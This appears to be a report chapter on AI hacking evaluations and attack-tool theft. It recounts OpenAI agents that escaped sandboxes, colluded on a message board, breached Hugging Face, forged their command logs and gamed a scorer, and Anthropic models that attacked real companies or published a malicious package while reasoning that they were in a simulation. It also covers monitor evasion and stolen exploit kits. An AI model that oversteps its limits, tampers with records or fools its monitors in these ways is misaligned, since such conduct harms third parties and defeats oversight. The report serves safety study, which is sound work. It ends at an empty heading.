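*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from 898 real software flaws, of which 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in Chrome's JavaScript engine and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. An agent receives the source code, a description of one flaw and an input that triggers it. It then has two hours to develop an exploit that runs unauthorised code on a target machine. As proof, it submits a "flag", a secret value that it should be able to read only by running such code. A judge model checks the record of the attempt for whether the agent used the intended flaw.

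The table shows the results from May 2026. The last column counts the successes that agents could repeat after the researchers switched standard defences back on.

| Model | Flags captured | Captured through the intended flaw | Repeated with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
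| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 captured 90 flags without using the intended flaw. Agents that did this had usually noticed an easier flaw nearby, but a few decided that the intended flaw was useless and searched for a new one.

Wang and colleagues warn that some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, so models that reached that conclusion may sometimes have been right. Opus 4.7 often stopped early for this reason, which the benchmark counts as a failure even when the conclusion is correct.

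The researchers also tried GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's usual safety filters on. The filters blocked it before it took any action in 88.2% of cases, and it made no progress towards an exploit in the rest. An evaluator who left the filters on would learn almost nothing about the model's skill, so OpenAI ran its own ExploitGym tests without them.

### From the test environment to Hugging Face

OpenAI ran the tests in isolated environments, called sandboxes, with no direct internet access. Agents could install software only through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted internally. Many agents used the same copy of Artifactory with the same password, so they could use it to communicate and possibly to escape their sandboxes.

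According to OpenAI's August technical report, the trouble started in training. In May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and an internal team had noticed some of this activity. The table lists the main events that followed.

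| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26–27 June | Agents taking ExploitGym gain administrator control of Artifactory. An alert leads staff to the test, but they let it continue. |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashes Artifactory. Staff discover the intrusion, rebuild the service and resume hacking tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board. |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shares them. |
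| 11–13 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers, gain administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure, and copy private data and source code. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was responsible. |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop ExploitGym. Staff find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contact the company. |
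| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible. |

Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. OpenAI had reduced both models' tendency to refuse hacking requests.

Researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' reasoning and messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents joined even though they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's security or its response, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from the published version.

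OpenAI (2026) first said that the models had broken in to get test solutions, but METR's investigators concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within four hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the right one for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a judge to disqualify them for getting flags this way, so they looked for ways to fool the judge. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not included that check. If so, the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks without attacking anybody.

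Some agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. They found a way to run one command while appearing to run another, and more than 7% of the records that the investigators examined contained false entries made this way. All the examples the investigators saw were small, easily noticed tests. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation reports that agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, since they were targeting the scorer. That is only mildly reassuring, because developers rely on automatic scorers and overseers where people can't check everything.

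### Impossible tasks and persistent agents

OpenAI later found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason longer were also more likely to join the board. Persistence helps with difficult tasks, but it also gives an agent working on an impossible task more time to look for ways to cheat.

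Training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a flaw that let it copy the hidden original and earned a reward for the copy. In another task, the agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website didn't let it set the time. It gained full control of the machine and changed the time directly, which also earned a reward.

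OpenAI reviewed records from the research model's training and found that cheating and unauthorised probing of infrastructure both became more common as training went on, as one would expect from the earlier experiments on reward hacking. OpenAI doesn't establish how much of the July attack came from this training and how much from the impossible tasks.

### Detection and repairs

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), language models that sort through the company's security alerts flagged the intrusion, and other models then reconstructed it from more than 17,000 recorded events. The company fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes at any time.

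OpenAI said in its July statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. But according to the August report, the alert that led to the discovery came three days after Hugging Face had gone public, and staff had already traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym in June. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from its research environment and put risky code inside virtual machines, with two independent layers of network controls. It also restricted access to the research model. Automatic monitors now read models' reasoning during training and testing, and staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the June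 alert also reached staff in time, and they let the test continue, so the pausing rule may matter as much as the better monitors.

According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the day before OpenAI disclosed its model's role in the breach, it said it had paused a different unreleased model after that model escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site.

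### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents. The company found a fourth in August and covered all four in its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional organisation's computers to find a secret. An outside company, Irregular, built the exercises. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. Anthropic also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. The Claude models kept their ordinary safety training but ran without the filters that block hacking in released products.

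The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. It found that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a Python package that did not exist on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The model set out to publish a malicious package under that name. At one point it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, so that it could get the email address it needed to register. Fifteen real systems installed the published package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies scanning new packages for malware.

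Claude Opus 4.7 failed to break into its fictional target, then found a real company with almost the same name. It attacked the company in four runs, and in the most aggressive one it downloaded user records and deleted an account. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise.

The other two models lost access to their targets. An internal research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model went looking for it on the internet. It ran tests to find out whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and broke into another organisation's system. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own access to its target and tried to quit eight times, but the quit command didn't work. It then broke into a stranger's system and read someone's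 personal information.

### Evidence the models discounted

In July, Anthropic said that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, since the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its view. It now says that the models showed biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they were reckless, pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

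The evidence is clearest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each piece of information the model had received during the incident, without context, to a fresh copy of the model. The copies judged that 79% of these pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated new information as a sign of the real internet in its reasoning only about 1% of the time. Early on, it noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, but it then decided that it was in a simulation.

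Researchers then replayed the incident from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. When they added evidence that the internet was real, the model acknowledged this possibility in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it took an out-of-bounds action about 45% of the time with or without this evidence, which suggests that its stated belief in a simulation did not determine its actions. When the researchers told it outright that the system was on the public internet, it never used its original route to upload the package, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

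A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came right before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. An overseer that works for hours may therefore need its limits repeated, or enforced by software.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, had already identified its target as real, so more evidence of that made no difference, but it touched the real system less often when given evidence that it lacked permission. A notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which it did so from about 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

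The internal research model's decision to stop may have been luck. When researchers replayed the incident from that moment, the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays. But when they gave it a working command for quitting without penalty, it always quit within four turns of discovering that its original target was gone.

Anthropic found no attempt by any of the four models to hide their actions. Each worked alone and pursued only the assigned task, unlike OpenAI's agents. But Mythos 5 may have been less than candid. It admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when researchers said the answer would stay private, compared with 13% otherwise. Researchers using tools to read its internal activity also found weak signs of doubts it hadn't expressed. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive, and METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

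Mythos 5's reasoning could mislead an overseer even without intent to deceive. One of Anthropic's monitoring models flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident when it could read the reasoning, and about 50% when the researchers removed the reasoning. Mythos 5's reasoning repeatedly stated that everything was simulated, which led the monitor to classify the attack as harmless.

### Engineering errors or faults in the models

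Ross McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, argues that the Hugging Face breach was mainly a failure of containment, and that security practices from the past three decades still determine how such cases turn out. He draws the same lesson from the incidents at Anthropic. Anthropic agrees that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated from the internet as intended.

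Better instructions would probably have helped too. In preliminary tests, OpenAI gave models taking ExploitGym the instructions and software it uses in its products, and their tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold.

But poor isolation can't explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unauthorised actions in that test too, although no barrier had failed.

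Different models also behave very differently in similar conditions, which they wouldn't if the environment were the whole explanation. Anthropic built simulated tests to compare them:

| Model | Severely harmful action in a hacking exercise | Attempt to escape the sandbox in ordinary computing work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
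| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The tasks could not be solved within the rules, and an automated auditor tried to draw out bad behaviour, so the rates in normal use are probably much lower. In the hacking exercise, the models that caused severe harm had correctly described their surroundings as at least partly fake. The tasks in the second column involved work such as software and data engineering, so the problem isn't confined to hacking.

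Training may explain some of the differences. Anthropic tested eight production models in a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, and none carried out the attack. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flawed scoring carried it out in 38% of runs. For Mythos 5's final training, Anthropic also left out some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, because it feared they made the model lazy. It now believes that leaving them out was a mistake.

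Both explanations therefore hold. A sealed environment protects outsiders from a model with poor judgement, but the model may behave just as badly the next time a barrier fails. Better judgement makes an attack less likely, but even Mythos 5.1 caused severe simulated harm in a third of the hacking runs, so it still needs a sealed environment.

### Which causes apply to overseers

Of these causes, impossible tasks may matter most for a red-teaming model. As developers make their products more secure, the model will more often face a target it can't break by legitimate means. If it earns rewards only for successful attacks, it will have a reason to attack the scorer or the test environment instead. GPT-Red already exploited ambiguous scoring during training. A developer could reduce this incentive by rewarding honest reports that an attack failed and giving the model a reliable way to quit.

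Isolation matters whenever an overseer can run code or use real tools. GPT-Red had a terminal during training, so its sandbox had to be secure. Petri usually avoids the problem because it simulates the target's tools, so any email the target sends reaches nobody. The danger returns when developers test a live product, as OpenAI did with the vending-machine agent. Developers also tend to run many copies of an overseer at once, and the copies could use any service they share to exchange messages.

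Some of the confusion in the Anthropic incidents is specific to hacking tests. A model in a capture-the-flag exercise often has to search a network for its target, and may not know which machines belong to the exercise. A red-teaming model usually receives a named target and a fixed way to reach it, such as one search result that it is allowed to rewrite. Its developer may also be able to keep more safeguards on. Filters against hacking would ruin ExploitGym, but a model that only writes prompt injections doesn't need to break into servers, so filters could still block that.

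Graders and monitors can have even tighter limits. Most of them only need to read a record and return a judgement, so withholding internet access and the ability to run code would do little to hinder their work.

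## Theft of attack tools and unauthorised access to them

Thieves have taken attack tools from an intelligence agency, a leading security company and a contractor that kept its code off the internet. In April 2026, a group of outsiders also gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. The harm from each loss depended mostly on what the outsiders obtained and how quickly other people could make it useless. A stolen AI overseer that is good at attacking would be harder to make useless than a stolen exploit, because the thief could use it to write new exploits.

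### EternalBlue

EternalBlue is an exploit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) developed for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. It let an attacker run code on another computer without a password or any action by its user. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced that it had NSA hacking tools and tried to auction them. The group published EternalBlue for free on 14 April 2017. Nobody has publicly established who the group was or how it got the tools.

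Microsoft had released a patch on 14 March, a month earlier. The NSA had reportedly warned the company about the flaw, which the agency's rules had let it keep secret until then. But a patch protects only the computers that have it installed. On 12 May, 59 days after the patch, a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread by itself to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It encrypted their files and demanded a ransom. British hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. The spread slowed when a security researcher registered a web address that the program checked before it ran. Microsoft also issued an emergency patch for Windows XP, which it had stopped supporting three years earlier.

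NotPetya followed on 27 June, 105 days after the patch was released. The attackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. Once inside a company's network, it spread using EternalBlue and a second stolen NSA exploit, along with passwords it collected from infected machines. The passwords let it move from an unpatched computer to patched ones. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but victims could not recover their files even if they paid.

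The US and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya. Attacks with the NSA's stolen tools cost more than $10 billion, according to a news report quoted in *FireEye Hacked* (Schneier, 2020). Nearly all of that damage came after a fix existed.

### FireEye's testing tools

In December 2020 the security company FireEye announced that a state-sponsored intruder had stolen its red team's tools (FireEye, 2020). A red team is a group authorised to imitate an attacker, and FireEye had used one to test its customers' defences for more than 15 years. While investigating, the company found that the intruder had got in through a tampered update to Orion, network-management software made by SolarWinds. The US government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

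FireEye did not know whether the thief meant to use the tools or publish them, so it released countermeasures when it announced the theft, more than 300 of them according to SiliconANGLE (2020). Most were detection rules, which tell security software how to recognise a tool, for instance by a distinctive string of text in its files or a pattern in its network traffic. FireEye wrote the rules for widely used free programs as well as its own products. It also listed the known flaws the tools exploited so organisations could patch those first. Anyone who then used an unaltered copy of a tool would risk being detected.

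When FireEye announced the theft, it said it had seen no one use the stolen tools. The US cybersecurity agency had received no reports of malicious use either, according to the Washington Examiner's *FireEye cybersecurity firm's 'Red Team' tools hacked in 'state-sponsored attack'*. Neither statement can rule out later use.

The countermeasures probably helped, but the theft was relatively easy to contain. None of the tools contained a zero-day. They relied on methods that other red teams already used, and FireEye had already released many of the tools to the public. Stealing them also doesn't seem to have been the goal, since the intruders mainly looked for information about FireEye's government customers, and a spy trying to stay unnoticed has little use for tools that defenders have just learned to recognise.

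Detection rules would do less to contain a stolen model. The developer could publish the attacks its red-teaming model had already found, and other companies could train their own models to resist them, as OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. But the thief could then use the stolen model to write different attacks.

### An insider at Trenchant

Trenchant, a subsidiary of the defence company L3Harris, develops zero-day exploits for the US government and a few allies. It stored its sensitive code on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia, Peter Williams used his access to that network to steal at least eight exploit components between April 2022 and August 2025. Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, became Trenchant's general manager in October 2024.

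Williams copied code from the network in Sydney and Washington onto a portable hard drive, according to court documents described in *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (Zetter, 2025). He moved it to a personal computer, removed anything that identified him or the company, and sent it to a Russian broker under the name John Taylor. An air gap keeps out people who attack over the internet, but Williams had authorised access to the network.

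Williams's first contract was worth about $240,000 and a later one $2 million. The broker paid part of the price after confirming that the code worked, and promised more if the code kept working. In one contract he agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. Both sides evidently expected a software maker to patch the flaws eventually, and priced the exploits accordingly.

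In October 2024, the month Williams was promoted, Trenchant learned that a foreign broker was selling a component of one of its products. It opened an internal investigation and had Williams oversee it. The investigation found no breach of the secure network, except that a former employee had improperly connected an air-gapped device to the internet. Trenchant fired one of Williams's subordinates, and prosecutors say Williams let the man take the blame. Williams kept selling. In June 2025 he signed a $500,000 contract and delivered the code days before he met FBI agents to discuss the theft. The agents confronted him with their evidence in August, and he confessed.

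Williams pleaded guilty on 29 October 2025 to two counts of theft of trade secrets. On 24 February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

The damage is hard to measure. The Justice Department puts the company's loss at $35 million, which matches an estimate Williams gave the FBI for two of the eight tools. Zetter, in *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay*, reports that the court set restitution at $11.3 million. Prosecutors said the exploits could have given Russia access to millions of devices. Williams's lawyer replied that Williams had chosen the tools he thought least likely to do harm. The announcements of the sentence do not mention any attack that used the tools.

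But the exploits did spread beyond Operation Zero, the Russian broker that bought them. Williams recognised code he had written being used by a South Korean broker, and he still sold Operation Zero at least one more tool. On the day he was sentenced, the US Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero and its owner, which makes it harder for the firm to do business but can't recover the code. The Treasury said, in a statement quoted by MeriTalk, that the firm had sold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user. Zetter, in *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, notes that the people sanctioned include a suspected member of Trickbot, a gang behind ransomware attacks on American hospitals.

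### An exploit kit with three owners

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces what can happen to exploits on the second-hand market. Coruna is a kit of 23 exploits for iPhones. Some of them take over the web browser when the user visits a page, and others then break through the phone's remaining defences. Google watched three groups use it during 2025:

| When in 2025 | Who used Coruna | How they used it |
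|---|---|---|
| February | A customer of a surveillance company | Highly targeted attacks |
| Summer | A suspected Russian espionage group | Hidden code in hacked Ukrainian websites, aimed at selected iPhone users |
| End of the year | Criminals operating from China | Fake finance and gambling sites, aimed at any vulnerable iPhone that visited |

The criminals added software that searched phones for cryptocurrency wallets and bank details. Each new user reached a wider set of victims than the one before.

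Google could not establish how the Coruna kit changed hands, and its account does not mention Trenchant. Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) reports that researchers think Coruna may have started as an American tool. The exploits' notes are in native English, which is consistent with an American origin but does not prove it.

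Apple had already patched the flaws by the time Google saw most of this activity. All three groups exploited a browser flaw that Apple had fixed in January 2024, and the criminals were still using it almost two years after the fix. Coruna does not work on the latest version of the iPhone's software, but its most advanced exploits rely on previously unpublished techniques for defeating Apple's general defences. Google warns that the groups can adapt those techniques to newly discovered flaws, so a buyer can still use some of what it learned from an exploit after the original flaw is patched.

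### Outsiders using Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg's anonymous source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration of the model.

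The group apparently needed no exploit to get in. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account of how it gained access. One member worked as a contractor for Anthropic and so already had some access. The group then guessed where the model was, using what it knew of Anthropic's past practices. That knowledge came from data that other hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that helps AI companies train models. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group guessed the model's web address.

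Anthropic confirmed much less than this. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through the environment of one of its vendors, and that it had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) instead reports that Anthropic had found no evidence of activity outside the vendor's environment. Anthropic made these statements while its investigation was still open, and they did not confirm how many users gained access or how they did so.

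The group still had access when Bloomberg reported on it on 21 April, so the access lasted at least two weeks. None of these reports gives an end date. eWeek puts the start a few days after the release, but Bloomberg, which saw the evidence, puts it on the day of the announcement.

Bloomberg's informant said the group used Mythos regularly but not for cybersecurity, and the coverage mentions no attack. A live demonstration can prove that somebody has access, but not what they did with it on other days. If Anthropic kept records of the group's requests, it would be better placed to know, but it has an obvious interest in finding that the use was harmless.

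David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was bound to happen. Anthropic had given the model to about 40 companies, and he reckoned that thousands of people in them could probably use it. He also said that China must already have got in, since a random online forum had. He offered no evidence for that, and the forum had the help of the contractor, which a foreign government might or might not have. His point about the number of users is more convincing, because each additional user is another person who might share a login or, like Williams, sell what they can access.

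### What the owner can take back

The forum's members were using a model that ran on computers they did not control. According to the published reports, they did not copy its weights. Anthropic could therefore shut them out. What an owner can do after a loss depends on which of these things the outsider has:

| What the outsider has | What the owner or others can do | What the outsider keeps |
|---|---|---|
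| A software exploit | Patch the flaw and publish detection rules | Use against unpatched machines; the technique |
| A stock of prompt injections or jailbreaks | Train newer models to resist them | Use against older models |
| Access to a model on someone else's servers | Close the account and check the records | Anything the model has already written |
| A copy of the weights | Fix flaws before the thief finds them | The ability to write new attacks |

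The forum's members had access to Mythos Preview for two weeks, which was long enough to get working exploits if they had wanted them, since Anthropic engineers without security training got some overnight. Closing the account would have stopped the members from getting more exploits from the model, but not from using any they had saved.

A thief with the model's weights could keep asking it for new exploits. Williams sold eight components in about three years, while Mythos Preview produced 181 exploits in Anthropic's Firefox experiment. The numbers are not directly comparable, because many of those exploits used known flaws and would have been worth little to a broker. But they suggest that a stolen model could much more quickly replace exploits that stop working when software makers patch the flaws. The Russian broker had to pay Williams extra to keep his exploits working, whereas someone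 with a stolen model could have it attempt the repairs.

A thief who runs a copy of the model privately would also avoid the controls a company can apply on its own servers, where it can filter requests, keep records and suspend users. If the model refuses to help with attacks, the thief can train it to stop refusing, which took little training for *ANCHOR*'s auditor. A thief who took a red-teaming model could skip this step, because its developer has already trained it to attack.

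The damage from a theft is limited partly because a large model needs a cluster of specialised processors, which an intelligence agency can supply more easily than an online forum. A stolen copy also receives no upgrades, and Panfilov and colleagues' results suggest that its jailbreaks would work less often as newer target models became more capable than it. A thief might improve the copy with further training, but that also takes skill and computing power.

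Old programs do not get safer when AI models improve, because somebody still has to find and fix each flaw. A developer whose model has been stolen could use its own copy to search the same programs before the thief does. How well the fixes protected people would then depend on how quickly they installed them. When WannaCry struck in 2017, a fix had been available for two months, but hundreds of thousands of computers were still vulnerable.

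### RAND's five levels

The usual framework for protecting weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, it identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each. It then sets five security levels. A company reaches a level when it could probably stop the kind of thief in that row:

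| Level | Thief | Main demands on the company |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic precautions such as passwords and software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities | Good ordinary corporate security, applied consistently |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Few copies of the weights, few people with access, and checks on those people |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states | Much stricter isolation, and protection of the weights even while the model is running |
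| SL5 | The same states' highest-priority operations | Isolated networks, physical limits on outgoing data, and purpose-built hardware |

Limiting outgoing data helps protect an attacking model's weights because they are so large. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, has a terabyte of weights. If the company caps outgoing data at one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than 11 days to send them all, even using the entire connection, and the company would have that long to detect the theft. The cap protects the exploits the model writes much less, since a one-megabyte exploit could be sent in a second.

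It would not have stopped Williams, because a portable hard drive can hold several terabytes. The company has to control both drives and people to guard against an insider, for example by barring storage devices from the rooms where the weights are kept and requiring two people to approve any copy. Trenchant's experience also suggests that nobody with access to the stolen material should oversee the investigation into its theft.

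The levels also barely cover who may use a model. A company could protect its weights well enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service and still fail to stop a contractor's friends from sending requests to the model. The forum's members seem to have been amateurs by RAND's standards. They got in through a colleague's legitimate access and a good guess, and the remedy was to check each user's permission at the point where the model receives requests, so that knowing the model's address would not be enough.

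A developer's secrets also include algorithmic insights, which means knowledge of how to build and train a model. A later RAND report extends the levels to these insights. A company can keep weights on a few secured servers, but insights also exist in documents, messages and employees' heads, and can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Some of this knowledge is already public for attacking models, since OpenAI has published GPT-Red's method.

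### Where the laboratories stand

Outsiders know little about how well laboratories meet these levels, partly because a company that described its defences in detail would help thieves. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The speaker stressed that no company had said this publicly. In a later report, RAND wrote that most leading developers might already be taking the measures that the lower levels require for protecting insights, which is consistent with the estimate.

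If the estimate is right, a laboratory could probably keep out an opportunistic hacker but could not count on stopping an insider like Williams, and would have little chance against the sort of state that broke into FireEye. Work on the top level, SL5, is at an early stage. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in 2026 and describes the attackers that SL5 has to withstand as having expertise years ahead of anything public. In the newsletter article *Securing AI from exfiltration*, multipliercg adds that laboratories' security teams want better protection but are trying not to slow development.

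An incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 provides rare evidence about a laboratory's internal security. About three weeks passed between the June alert that led staff to the ExploitGym test and their decision to stop the test. This delay shows that an intruder with a foothold in a research environment might have had weeks to work before anyone responded decisively. The incident did not test the security of OpenAI's weights, which may be much better protected.

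The intruders in that case were also models, whereas RAND wrote its levels with human thieves in mind. multipliercg lists a model that copies its own weights to an outside computer as a separate danger. The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed involved no such copying, as far as their reports show. But a red-teaming model works inside its developer's network and has been trained to get around other systems' defences. The developer should therefore treat it as a possible insider threat and keep its working environment well separated from the servers that hold its weights.

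Fewer people need access to an overseer than to a product, which makes the overseer easier to guard in that respect. GPT-Red has no customers, so OpenAI can keep it on a small number of machines and let only a few employees send it requests. Anthropic could not do that with Mythos Preview, because the model was meant to help many organisations secure their software, and each of them needed access.

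## Defenders' tools turned to attack

Criminals can often get good attack tools without breaking into the companies that make them. They pirate commercial security-testing software or download tools that researchers publish for free. They can also pay for a public AI model and manipulate it into helping. The best-documented case is the misuse of Cobalt Strike, a program that security teams use to imitate an intruder.

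### Cobalt Strike

The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* dates Cobalt Strike to 2012. The security company Fortra bought it in 2020. Red teams use it to carry out the part of an attack that follows the first break-in. The tester installs a small program called a Beacon on one computer, where it runs commands sent from a server the tester controls. The tester can then explore the network and take over other machines to see whether the defenders notice. A criminal can do the same and then install ransomware.

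Fortra checks who its customers are. It even refused to sell a copy to Microsoft, whose investigators wanted to study the program, according to Microsoft's *Inside the fight against hackers who disrupted hospitals and jeopardized lives*. But criminals stole older versions and "cracked" them, altering the software so that it runs without a valid licence. The UK's National Crime Agency traces the popularity of these copies, which criminals download from illegal marketplaces, to the mid-2010s. Legal versions come with training guides and videos, so criminals need little skill or money to use the program.

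In 2021 attackers used a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike, a tool for testing network defences, against Ireland's public health service. They got in by tricking an employee with an email, moved between hospitals for weeks, and controlled more than 80% of the computer system by the time they demanded a ransom. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links cracked copies to more than 68 ransomware attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries.

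### Taking the servers down

A Cobalt Strike server found on the internet may belong to a criminal or to a legitimate customer. Fortra, which makes the software, puts a unique licence number, or watermark, in every copy it sells, and this number often survives in cracked copies. In early 2023 the company gave Microsoft a list of more than 200 illegitimate watermarks, linked to 3,500 unauthorised servers.

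On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York allowed the two companies and an association of health organisations to disrupt those servers, after their lawyers argued that the criminals were infringing copyright. The plaintiffs seized 153 American web domains, so that infected computers contacted Microsoft instead of the criminals, and asked hosting companies to take down more than 1,900 internet addresses. Within months, the number of cracked servers that Microsoft detected each day had fallen by 50% in the United States but only 25% worldwide. American hosting companies respond quickly to copyright notices, and criminals were already moving their servers to China and Russia.

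Police joined the effort the following year. In one week in June 2024, the National Crime Agency and its partners acted against 690 unlicensed Cobalt Strike installations in 27 countries, and 593 were offline by the end of the week. In March 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80% in two years. It also said that copies were taken down, on average, less than a week after detection in the United States and less than two weeks after detection worldwide.

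Independent counts were less encouraging. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks malicious internet activity, counts the servers that criminals use to control infected computers. Its *Botnet Threat Update* (2025) shows the number running Cobalt Strike still rising in early 2025, just as Fortra announced its success. The two figures don't strictly conflict, because Fortra counted copies and one copy can run on many servers. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2026) does show a steep fall, along with the rise of a free alternative called Sliver.

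| Period | Cobalt Strike servers | Sliver servers | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 3,737 | 495 | 4,232 |
| January–June 2025 | 4,107 | 1,177 | 5,284 |
| July–December 2025 | 3,451 | 1,904 | 5,355 |
| January–June 2026 | 1,110 | 3,008 | 4,118 |

Spamhaus leaves open whether takedowns caused the fall or criminals changed tools. Many seem to have changed tools, since the combined total in the last column was only 3% lower in early 2026 than in late 2024. Sliver is open-source, so anyone may download and alter its code. It has no licence fee or list of paying customers, so the watermarks and copyright claims that worked against cracked Cobalt Strike would be little use against it.

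Other counts differ. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) reports that Sliver dropped out of the five most common attack tools in 2025, while Cobalt Strike still accounted for more than half of all servers running such tools, down from about two-thirds in 2024. Part of that decline occurred because the company started tracking more tools. The report attributes Cobalt Strike's continued popularity partly to criminals' familiarity with it and partly to a leak of its source code, which court orders cannot undo.

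Persistent takedowns made cracked copies less convenient, especially where hosting companies cooperated. Vetting customers did not keep the program away from criminals, but it may have kept some from getting the newest versions, which Fortra had made harder to crack.

### AI versions of the same tools

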